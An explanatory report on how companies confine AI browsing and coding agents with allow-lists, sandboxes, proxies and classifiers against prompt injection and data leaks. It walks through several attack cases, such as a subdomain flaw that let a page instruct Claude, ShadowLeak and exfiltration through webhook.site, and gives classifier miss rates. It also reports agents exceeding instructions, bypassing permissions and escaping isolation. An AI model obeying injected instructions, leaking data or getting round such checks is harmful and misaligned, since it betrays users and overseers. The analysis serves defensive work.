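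Anthropic's advice to users is more cautious than the product's design. It recommends starting with trusted sites and avoiding both unfamiliar sites and those with content from unknown users. It strongly advises against using the agent for financial accounts, medical information, legal documents or work accounts with sensitive company data. Someone who followed all of this advice would give up most of the popular sites in the Comet data as well as the unfamiliar ones, which is more than a short allow-list would rule out. For organisations that handle sensitive data, Anthropic recommends a restrictive allow-list.

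## Company agents limited to approved sites and tools

A company can often predict which sites an agent will need, because much office work repeats the same steps in the same software. A fixed list therefore blocks less of that work than it would of someone's browsing at home. After running a browser agent in users' logged-in accounts for a year, Vardanyan (2025) concluded in *Building Browser Agents* that companies should go further and give up on general-purpose browsing agents, because prompt injection makes them unsafe by design. Vardanyan founded FillApp, and so has a commercial interest in the kind of agent the paper recommends.

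### The case for specialised agents

Vardanyan argues that defences relying on human or automated judgement make prompt injection less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Users stop reading permission requests, and a classifier that scans pages has to read the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker can write text that looks harmless to the classifier or manipulates it too. Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent that can reach email, bank accounts and company systems.

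The alternative is to use ordinary code, outside the model, to control what the agent can reach. Vardanyan gives the example of an agent that extracts customer records from one system and uses them to update Salesforce, the sales software. The code should restrict the agent's network access to those two systems' domains, so a hijacked agent can't send records to an outside server.

The agent can still do damage inside Salesforce. Customer records often include text that customers wrote, such as enquiries, and an attacker could inject instructions there to delete or alter other records. Vardanyan's code would also block clicks on anything labelled with words such as "delete", "refund" or "transfer" until the user confirms. That rule misses a delete button that shows only an icon, and Vardanyan mentions that even well-known form builders leave some buttons unlabelled. The rule also wouldn't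 stop the agent from typing a false phone number into a record, because the agent's job includes typing into records.

Vardanyan would replace the general agent with several narrow ones:

- An assistant agent reads and summarises pages but can't click, type or open tabs.
- A research agent can navigate and search, but only on named domains such as LinkedIn and public news sites, and it can't press buttons labelled "send", "post" or "delete".
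- A data entry agent fills in particular forms, often without being able to leave the site.

The premise about failure rates has weakened since 2025, because attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeed well under 1% of the time in the company's own browser tests. But new attacks still get through. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes one that security researchers presented in August 2026. When a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox, the attack stole Gmail data, shared the user's Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Borah works for Akto, which sells security software for agents.

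Many companies would approve Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, so a single list of all approved sites might not have prevented much of this loss. An agent that could reach only Gmail would probably have lost only what was in Gmail. Most of the protection in Vardanyan's design therefore comes from giving each agent a short list, and a company that gives every agent the full list gives up much of that protection.

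Vardanyan doesn't measure how much the restrictions reduce the agent's usefulness. The agent completed 45 of 53 challenges (about 85%) on WebGames, a benchmark for browser agents, compared with about 50% for the best agent the benchmark's makers tested and 95.7% for humans. But the test didn't compare task completion with and without an allow-list, and the eight failures came from weak vision, slow reactions and imprecise control, not from blocked sites. The claim that specialised agents are more reliable rests on Vardanyan's experience of running one.

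### What administrators can restrict

The main vendors now let companies set limits of this kind, though their lists work differently.

| Product | What an administrator can list | Starting position | What happens at an unlisted site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Sites to allow and sites to block | The administrator adds the lists | Claude can't use the site, and the user has to contact the administrator |
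| OpenAI's Codex | Sites and desktop programs | The administrator sets the default to "Allow" or "Block" | Under "Block", the agent can't use the site, and the user can't override this |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Sites and desktop programs | Any site or program | The agent can open the site but can't act on it |

Anthropic suggests a pilot in which a few employees use the agent on specific, trusted sites. The customer can then expand the list. The same list applies to the Chrome extension and the browser built into Anthropic's desktop app, so an administrator maintains only one. A block overrides any permission the user has given, and Anthropic tells users in its permissions guide to contact their administrator if they can't reach a site. Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about whether the extension is on or off by default for Enterprise customers, so an administrator should check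 the setting.

OpenAI's controls are more detailed. *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains how to write rules by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to tell sites apart. Each site can have separate rules for access, uploads, downloads and debugging tools. For example, an administrator could let an agent read a supplier's catalogue but block it from uploading files there. The agent might still type confidential text into a form on the site, since that isn't an upload.

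Even when an "Allow" rule in Codex covers a site, the agent may still have to ask the user before using it. An ordinary approval lasts for one request or one conversation. If several rules match a site, "Block" takes precedence. The rules match ordinary Windows programs by the publisher's verified signature rather than by file name, which anyone can change.

Microsoft's allow-list stops the agent from acting on unlisted sites but not from opening them, according to the company's April 2026 documentation of a preview version. If an administrator permits only microsoft.com and the Edge browser, the agent can still open the search engine Bing from Edge's search bar, though it can't then click or type on the page. Just opening a page can leak data if the data is in the web address.

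Companies can close this gap by also restricting the browser, as Microsoft recommends. They can't use Microsoft's network gateway for Copilot Studio agents instead, because it doesn't cover requests from the computer use tool, according to Microsoft's documentation.

Other vendors offer similar controls. Administrators of Comet Enterprise, the business version of Perplexity's browser, can let the agent work across the whole browser or only on specific domains, CIO Dive reports. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies for allowing and blocking web addresses, although Chrome's browsing agent was not yet available to company-managed users in May 2026. Enterprise administrators of OpenAI's browser, Atlas, can switch its agent off entirely, according to OpenAI. The company describes Atlas as a beta for business customers and suggests they evaluate it with low-risk data.

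### How far companies narrow their agents

Many companies restrict agents far more than a site list would. Between April and November 2025, researchers interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, *Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). The main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot.

Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68% take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams give their agent a fixed sequence of tasks. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up a patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each stage but can't add a new one. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works in an isolated copy of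 the company's systems.

Reliability is often a bigger reason for these limits than security. The interviewed teams put correct output first, and 38% of survey respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge. An agent with fewer choices has fewer ways to go wrong, even when nobody is attacking it. A narrow list may therefore help an agent finish the tasks the list still allows, which would partly offset the loss of the tasks it blocks. Pan and colleagues don't measure either effect.

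The same design choices also provide much of the security. Six teams let their agents read but not change anything. One of these agents investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. Three teams use sandboxes, isolated environments where the agent can't affect live systems. Another team puts its own layer of software between the agent and the production tools. One team gives the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but has found that the agent can get around them when a tool's permissions conflict with a document's.

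These agents also make little use of the open web. About 90% take information from databases and 69% retrieve confidential data, while only 34.5% retrieve lasting public data. Blocking most public sites would probably have little effect on many of them. But these percentages come from fewer than 30 systems, and Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own networks and events at Berkeley.

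The sample also favours narrow agents, and a larger survey wouldn't fix this, because Pan and colleagues studied agents that companies had managed to deploy. Prototypes in the same survey ran for substantially more steps. An agent for finding new suppliers, for example, may have stayed a prototype because nobody could make it safe on the open web. The survey shows that companies can get useful work from tightly limited agents, but not how much useful work they gave up. More capable models may also have made these findings outdated since the interviews ended in November 2025.

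In December 2025, the advisory firm Gartner went further and recommended that companies block all AI browsers until they could manage the risks, which amounts to an empty allow-list. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes the firm's analysts as telling security chiefs to block the browsers "in the foreseeable future".

An allow-list would address only some of Gartner's concerns. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that these concerns include prompt injection, passwords lost to phishing sites, costly purchasing mistakes and employees who have the agent complete their security training. A list blocks most phishing sites, but it doesn't stop an agent from ordering the wrong part from an approved supplier or clicking through a course on the company's own training site. For those problems, a company needs limits on actions, such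 as a spending cap.

### When one entry admits too much

A list can also fail because an entry covers more than its author intended. The Claude extension had a list of sites that could send it instructions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it accepted prompts from every subdomain of claude.ai, meaning any site whose address ends in that name. An administrator's list controls where the agent can go rather than who can instruct it, but it can contain the same mistake.

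One of those subdomains hosted a CAPTCHA, a test for telling humans from bots, made by another company, Arkose Labs. The CAPTCHA had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let an outsider run code as if it belonged to the site. Because the extension trusted the subdomain, that code could give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The user only had to visit a malicious page for the attack to work. According to Borah, about three million people used the extension.

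Arkose Labs had fixed the CAPTCHA by 19 February 2026, and Anthropic changed the extension in version 1.0.41 to accept only an exact match with claude.ai. Anthropic's change matters more for designing allow-lists because it also protects against flaws in anything else the company hosts on a subdomain.

Administrators can easily make the same mistake. Copilot Studio accepts entries that cover all of a site's subdomains, and Codex accepts patterns that cover several hosts. Such entries save work because business software often spreads its pages over many subdomains. But companies also use subdomains for surveys, help desks and marketing pages that run other firms' code. Broad entries are riskier still on shared hosting. Microsoft's sample tasks for Copilot Studio use pages on a subdomain of its cloud storage service, where every customer's storage account gets its own subdomain. An administrator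 who allowed all of the service's subdomains would let the agent use pages uploaded by any customer, including an attacker.

### Which company tasks fit a fixed list

A fixed list suits work that returns to the same few sites. Typical examples are Microsoft's sample tasks of copying details from an invoice into a form, adding products to an inventory, and looking up the manager and value of an investment portfolio. Vardanyan's Salesforce example and the insurance reviews that Pan and colleagues describe also fit. If one of these agents tries to visit an unfamiliar site, something has probably gone wrong, so blocking the visit does almost no harm.

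Allow-listing suits only part of procurement. An agent can reorder from existing suppliers with a stable list, but to find a better supplier it has to visit the sites of companies the buyer doesn't know yet. Suppose an accounts team processes 500 invoices a month in the same two systems, so its agent needs only two entries. If a purchasing team makes 100 purchases a month, compares five suppliers for each and finds that one supplier in five is new, its agent needs 100 new entries every month. An administrator facing that many requests may start approving them without much checking, as users do with permission prompts, or may add broad entries to save time.

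An allow-list can harm research without anyone noticing. Vardanyan's research agent might answer a question about a competitor from LinkedIn and the news, but miss a court filing or a trade association's report because those sites aren't on its list. It would still deliver a finished summary, and graders could count the task as completed unless they knew what was missing.

Recruiting requires visiting unfamiliar sites and taking risky actions. An agent limited to a fixed list of sites can search LinkedIn for candidates, but it can't open their personal sites or portfolios. Vardanyan suggests removing LinkedIn's message area from the page before the model receives it, so that even a hijacked agent can't leak private conversations. The agent then can't read candidates' replies, and the ban on "send" buttons prevents it from contacting anyone. These limits also don't protect the shortlist. A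 candidate could hide an instruction in their profile telling the agent to rank them first, and the agent could obey without leaving LinkedIn or pressing a forbidden button.

For research and supplier searches, companies can restrict what data the agent can access instead of which sites it can visit. Microsoft lets administrators control whether its Researcher agent can access work data when it uses a computer to browse. Borah similarly advises keeping email, source code and cloud controls out of the browser profiles that agents use. An agent with no private data and no logins can visit unfamiliar sites with much less risk, though its searches may still reveal what the company plans to buy.

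The open-web agent eventually has to pass its findings to a person or agent that can act on them. If it passes its notes to an agent with access to the company's data, any prompt injection it copied from a web page goes with them. A purchasing team could reduce that risk by passing on only fixed fields, such as a supplier's name, a part number and a price, and having an employee check them before the second agent places an order.

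## Coding agents behind a network allow-list

A fixed allow-list suits programming better than purchasing or research, because most software projects use the same few kinds of site, such as package registries like npm and PyPI for ready-made code and hosts like GitHub for their own code. But a coding agent also writes and runs programs, any of which could send data over the internet. The restriction therefore has to cover every program the agent starts, as well as the pages it opens.

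### How a sandbox and a proxy confine the agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run its commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user adds. It has no direct internet connection, so its requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against an allow-list.

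If an attacker hides an instruction in a package's documentation and the agent tries to send the attacker a file of passwords, the sandbox runs the command but the proxy refuses the connection.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that network limits and file limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys. Without file limits, it could alter system files to escape the network limits. By default, sandboxed commands can still read almost the whole computer, including stored passwords, so preventing theft depends mostly on the network allow-list. Users can also give the agent a placeholder instead of a real password. The proxy then inserts the real password only in requests to sites the user has chosen.

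Claude Code's list of permitted domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, the user can allow it for the session or permanently. An administrator can instead fix the list, so that requests to any other domain fail. In auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check, the agent names the domains that a command needs, a classifier reviews them with the command, and they stay open only while that command runs.

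The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, the text commands that programs and users give the operating system. Claude's tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work inside the sandbox, and most database software can't use the proxy. Users can exempt such tools, but an exempted tool has full access to the machine and the network.

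Settings in a downloaded project can also loosen the sandbox, unless an administrator has made it compulsory. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by processing those files only after the user agrees. Isolation can fail on a larger scale too. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

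OpenAI's Codex separates downloading from the agent's own work. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version first runs a setup script with full internet access to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the project's configured secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default. This separation keeps most of the benefit of a package registry without letting the agent contact one, but it fails when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package. A malicious package could also steal the secrets during setup, when it would have access to both them and the internet.

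When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) permits connections to expected domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches in this setup use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so the agent can read about an unfamiliar software library without sending a request to an unfamiliar server.

### Which domains the usual presets include

OpenAI warns that finding the right domains to allow may take trial and error, so Codex offers a preset of 71 domains called "Common dependencies". The cloud version of Claude Code has a similar preset called "Trusted", which Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists in full. The table gives examples from both.

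| Kind of site | Codex: "Common dependencies" | Claude Code: "Trusted" |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosts | github.com, gitlab.com, bitbucket.org | github.com, gist.github.com, gitlab.com, bitbucket.org |
| Package registries | npmjs.org, pypi.org, crates.io | npmjs.org, pypi.org, crates.io |
| Ready-made software environments | docker.io, gcr.io, quay.io | hub.docker.com, gcr.io, ghcr.io |
| Linux distributions | ubuntu.com, debian.org | ubuntu.com, all subdomains of nixos.org |
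| Large technology platforms | azure.com, google.com | azure.com, all subdomains of amazonaws.com and googleapis.com |

Package registries are hard to leave off an allow-list because an agent often can't build or test a project without the packages it depends on. Anthropic warns that installation scripts fail if the agent has no network access. Code hosts are even harder to leave off because they hold the project itself. According to Kiro's *Internet Access*, Amazon's coding agent can reach GitHub and GitLab even at its strictest setting, so that it can copy the code and propose changes.

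But strangers can publish on these sites, so malware in a package or a prompt injection in its documentation can arrive from a permitted domain. Willison pointed out in March 2026 that auto mode allowed installing a project's listed packages by default. That default wouldn't have protected a project that didn't specify exact package versions from an attack that morning through LiteLLM, a widely used package.

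Strangers can also receive data through some allowed domains. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* warns that Codex's "Common dependencies" allow-list includes several such domains, and that attacks researchers have demonstrated still work. Codex users can limit the agent to request types that normally only read data, which blocks ordinary uploads but not data included in a web address.

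Anthropic controls access to GitHub more precisely. In cloud sessions, a separate proxy keeps the user's real GitHub credentials away from the agent and lets the agent upload code only to the branch it is working on. Through GitHub's API, the agent can reach only the projects attached to the session. If an injection led the agent to try to push the user's code to Eve's project, the proxy would block it, while still allowing the GitHub access the agent needs for its work.

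### Fewer interruptions

A sandbox can make an agent more autonomous because the user no longer has to approve each command that stays within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts in Claude Code after it introduced the sandbox. In the code editor Cursor, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

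Prompts and stops are different measures, and the two products may have asked for approval at different points, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better. Both figures suggest that a firm limit can replace many small decisions. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives this as the reason for running commands without network access instead of building more detailed lists of permitted commands. Zed, another code editor, now also sandboxes its agent's terminal and blocks network requests by default.

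Neither figure measures completed work, and an agent can work without interruption and still write worse code. Cursor found that when a cloud agent lacks part of a normal development environment, often the only sign is a slight drop in the quality of its work. A domain missing from the allow-list could have the same effect. For example, an agent that can't download a testing tool might deliver code it hasn't tested properly. To measure how much an allow-list harms an agent's work, researchers would have to run the same programming tasks with and without it.

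### Approval fatigue and auto mode

Without a sandbox, much of the protection depends on users reading each request. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user and may have paid less attention.

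Fewer prompts may therefore make people more careful with the rest, although testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking about bigger decisions may help more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will have been about design rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans.

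By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python. Because a Python program can run almost anything, a rule like this permits nearly every command in practice.

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. As in Claude in Chrome, a probe warns the agent about likely injections and a classifier checks actions against the user's request. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages, so neither can mislead it directly. The agent can read files and edit code within the project without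 the classifier's approval.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check reviews everything the filter flagged. The second check lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but it also clears some dangerous actions the filter had caught. The share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17% when the agent did more than the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% for artificial attempts to leak data.

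A wrongful block does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to continue. If 0.4% of actions are wrongly blocked, a session of 200 actions would include fewer than one such block on average. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The 17% is less certain than the other rates because it comes from only 52 real actions. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but took the user's request to permit more than it did. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

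Outside testing on ambiguous requests found far higher error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes a test with 128 scenarios, including deleting old branches and restarting services. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the harmless actions and let through 81% of those labeled dangerous, partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

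| Test of auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary actions | 0.4% | – |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | – | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |
| Commands from the study of paid testers | – | 11% |
| Ambiguous scenarios described by BestHub | 19.8% | 81% |

The range is so wide partly because some dangers are easier to recognise than others. Sending passwords to an unknown server is almost always wrong, while deleting a branch may be what the user wanted. A network allow-list helps most with leaks, which the classifier already catches fairly well, and doesn't prevent deletions inside the project.

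Newer models may already resist most prompt injections on their own. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. No attack succeeded in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded with approvals switched off and no added safeguards. Automatic review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: Codex's Auto-review feature lowered attack success from 19.03% to 5.83%.

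A classifier that relies on the user's request can't help when the request itself is malicious. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented the theft. Willison also trusts such limits more than any AI-based defence. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not instead of one.

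### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared network controls with other defences against the same attack. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small language model that runs on an ordinary computer, and put a secret in the text the agent could see. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The page's title, description, main text or one of its links contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server.

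The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%, although the paper's abstract gives about 89%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

In half of the 480 runs, the instruction was to split the secret into four pieces and send them separately. This can defeat a filter that checks for a complete password, but it also gave the small model more chances to make a mistake. The agent contacted the attacker in about 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it had to send the secret whole. Splitting doesn't affect an allow-list, because an allow-list checks only the request's destination.

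Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Contact succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83% | 0% |
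| Blocking words such as "password" in web addresses | 23% | 0% |
| Blocking random-looking text in web addresses | 0% | 0% |

The model tried to obey the attacker every time, and the allow-list blocked every attempt. The blocking was almost certain in advance, because Lan and colleagues put the attacker on a domain clearly outside the four-domain allow-list. They acknowledge that a real attacker could use a compromised site on the list.

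The evidence for redirect checks is weaker than it looks, partly because the attack pages in this comparison didn't use redirects. The check blocked numeric addresses, suspicious domain endings and words such as "leak" and "collect". The paper's example attacks had "collect" in the web address, so an attacker who used a different word and an ordinary domain might have got through.

The last two filters in the table only inspect outgoing requests, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send one. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23% with one filter and 0% with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how information about the monitoring would reach the model.

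The experiment also provides little evidence about usefulness, because it didn't measure how many summaries the agent completed with each defence. If the list of four domains also controlled which pages the agent could open, it would block almost everything a user might ask about. The 88% figure can't be used to predict how often current products leak data, because the model was small, its instructions were minimal, the secret was in plain view, and newer models resist such attacks far better. The allow-list result is more likely to carry over to other models, because a proxy blocks requests to unlisted domains regardless of the model's behaviour.

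### When a permitted domain carries data out

A default allow-list can include a site that lets an attacker steal data, as happened with Google's coding editor Antigravity. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* found that the list of sites Antigravity's browser could open included webhook.site, a public service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. It may have been on the list because developers use such services to test software. Willison recounts how a poisoned online guide could make the agent collect credentials and code from the user's project and send them out through the browser.

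Google could have closed this route by removing webhook.site, an entry few users would miss, from the default allow-list. But Agentpedia, a site about AI coding tools, reported in March 2026 that the entry was still there and that a newer demonstration had sent source code to it. Removing it would not have prevented all data theft, because PromptArmor also found three ways to steal data without the browser tools.

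Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can see only the folders the user has shared. In the Cowork leak, the proxy correctly allowed uploads to Anthropic's file service but didn't check whose account they were for, so the user's files could go to the attacker's account. Anthropic couldn't just delete the allow-list entry that caused the leak, because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's API to work.

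Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own access token. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. The agent can still contact Anthropic, but only on behalf of its user. OpenAI's sample policy for Codex allows every subdomain of openai.com, so it would need a similar check for each subdomain that accepts uploads from any customer.

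Anthropic now describes an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", meaning it gives the agent every function at that domain. The email app Superhuman had a similar problem in January 2026. It allowed images from docs.google.com, but that domain also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a web address. Superhuman issued a fix.

Data can also leave through a permitted domain without an attacker. After an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Its classifier now also checks whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted project, a distinction that a list of domains can't make.

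A domain is safe to permit only if nobody hostile can receive data there. A documentation site that accepts nothing from visitors would usually pass this test. GitHub, public package registries and shared cloud storage fail it because anyone can open an account, yet these are the sites coding agents need most.

Checking accounts as well as domains can make such sites safer, but it takes more work. By default, Claude Code's local proxy doesn't read encrypted traffic. It relies on the site name a program supplies, and Anthropic warns that the program could give a permitted name while connecting to a different site. To check accounts, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and apply a separate rule for each service. A company could reasonably do this for GitHub and its own cloud storage, but probably not for all 71 domains in OpenAI's preset.

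## OpenAI's check on individual web addresses

An agent can leak private data just by opening a web page, because the site receives the full address the agent requested, and sites commonly log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a hostile page that gets an agent to open an address on the attacker's server with private data added at the end, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. The attacker can then read the data in the server's log. The user may not notice, because the agent can send the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

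*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a leak of this kind in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. The agent, which had access to a user's Gmail, read an email from the attacker, found an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox, and opened a web address containing them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's network controls could not have detected or blocked it. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The final version of the attack worked every time in Radware's tests, while the similarly worded restructuring email that OpenAI describes worked half the time.

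### Why OpenAI didn't rely on trusted sites

An allow-list of well-known sites would have blocked the attacker's server in that case. OpenAI accepts that such a list helps but gives two reasons for not relying on it. The first is that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain, pass a check that covers only that domain, and end on an attacker's server.

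ChatGPT had this problem. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that an earlier check always accepted links to bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the listed sites, so anyone whose page appeared in Bing had a link that would pass the check. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can also chain redirects so that every intermediate step looks legitimate. They recommend checking the whole chain, which a well-built allow-list could do, so redirects are a stronger argument against simple lists than against lists in general.

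OpenAI's other reason is that people visit far more than a handful of popular sites. A strict list therefore produces frequent warnings, and users learn to click through them, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. Users can click through only if they can override the list. If an administrator has fixed it, the agent can't do work that needs an unlisted site.

### Three addresses, step by step

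OpenAI's alternative is to check the exact address instead of the site. A program called a crawler explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in its index is unlikely to contain anything private from a conversation.

When an agent is about to open an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for exactly that address in the index. If it finds a match, the page loads without a prompt. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI calls this check Safe Url and says it also applies to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Google's Chrome has a similar check on addresses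 that its model writes.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to plan a weekend in Porto and gives it her passport number for the booking. The agent first tries to open a guide to small hotels on a local newspaper's site. The crawler has recorded the article's address, so the page loads, even though few people outside Porto have heard of the newspaper.

Next, the agent tries to open a travel site's search results for Alice. The address contains her dates, the number of guests and her preferred price, a combination the crawler has never seen. The address is harmless, but the agent has to find another page or ask Alice.

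Finally, in a comment on one of the pages, Eve tells the agent to open an address on her server with the passport number at the end. The index doesn't contain that address either, so the software stops the agent from opening it automatically. The check can't distinguish this address from the one for the harmless search. Alice might spot her passport number in the warning, but not if Eve has told the agent to encode it, since many ordinary addresses also contain long strings of random-looking characters.

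| Address the agent wants to open | List of well-known sites | OpenAI's check |
|---|---|---|
| Article on a small newspaper's site | Blocked | Loads |
| Personalised results on a major travel site | Loads | Another source, or a warning |
| Eve's server, with the passport number added | Blocked | Another source, or a warning |
| Redirect to Eve's server through a well-known site, with the number added | Loads if the list checks only the first domain | Another source, or a warning |
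| A page of Eve's that the crawler has recorded | Blocked | Loads |

The redirect fails OpenAI's check because the address the agent opens has to contain the passport number, and no public copy of that address exists. The last row shows the downside of keeping the web open, which is that Eve's site can be in the index like anyone else's.

### What stays open and what becomes harder

The check lets an agent open any public page that the crawler has recorded, even on a site that neither the user nor OpenAI has considered. Nobody has to approve a small hotel, a local clinic or a new supplier in advance. This is a large advantage for research and price comparison, where a fixed list does the most harm.

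Pages behind a login are harder to check, because a crawler that reads only public pages can't record them. In the Comet data, Google's document apps and email accounted for 23% of requests, and the addresses of a user's own documents and messages are normally private. ChatGPT can often reach such material through a connector instead of a web address, but a browser agent has to open the pages. OpenAI doesn't explain in its two posts how Atlas avoids constant warnings on sites where the user is logged in.

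New pages are also a problem until the crawler finds them. An agent asked about a product recall an hour after the announcement may have to use an older article. Forms are a more lasting problem, because many sites put the user's choices into the address of the results page, as the travel site did. Flight searches, property listings and library catalogues often work this way, and no crawler could record every combination.

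Users can get around some of these obstacles by supplying the address themselves. ChatGPT appears to treat any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of that chat, according to security researcher Johann Rehberger's Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. This is sensible when Alice types the address of a new page, but riskier when she pastes in a stranger's email, which could contain addresses that have never been in the index. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) had suggested refusing to open any links when a prompt contains pasted text, which would close that gap but also prevent many ordinary requests.

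It is unclear how often the check hinders agents. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the share of addresses that match the index or the share of warnings that concern harmless links. It refers readers to a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, for technical details.

Even with a high match rate, most warnings could be false alarms. The agent in the earlier example opens 10,000 pages a year, ten of them hostile. If the index contained 95% of the harmless addresses the agent needs, about 500 harmless addresses a year would fail the check. There would be only ten leaks, even if every hostile page got the agent to compose a leaking address. If each failure produced a warning, about 98% of the warnings would be false.

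Sending the agent to another source avoids many of those warnings, but it can keep the user from noticing what the agent missed, as a fixed list does in research. Alice might never learn that the agent skipped the only hotel with a room free on her dates.

### How attackers got past earlier checks

OpenAI arrived at this design after several weaker ones failed. In early 2023, Rehberger reported a related leak through images that ChatGPT displayed. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added its first check, url_safe, in December 2023, but left it out of the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone. Rehberger and others found ways around it, and OpenAI tightened it around August 2025.

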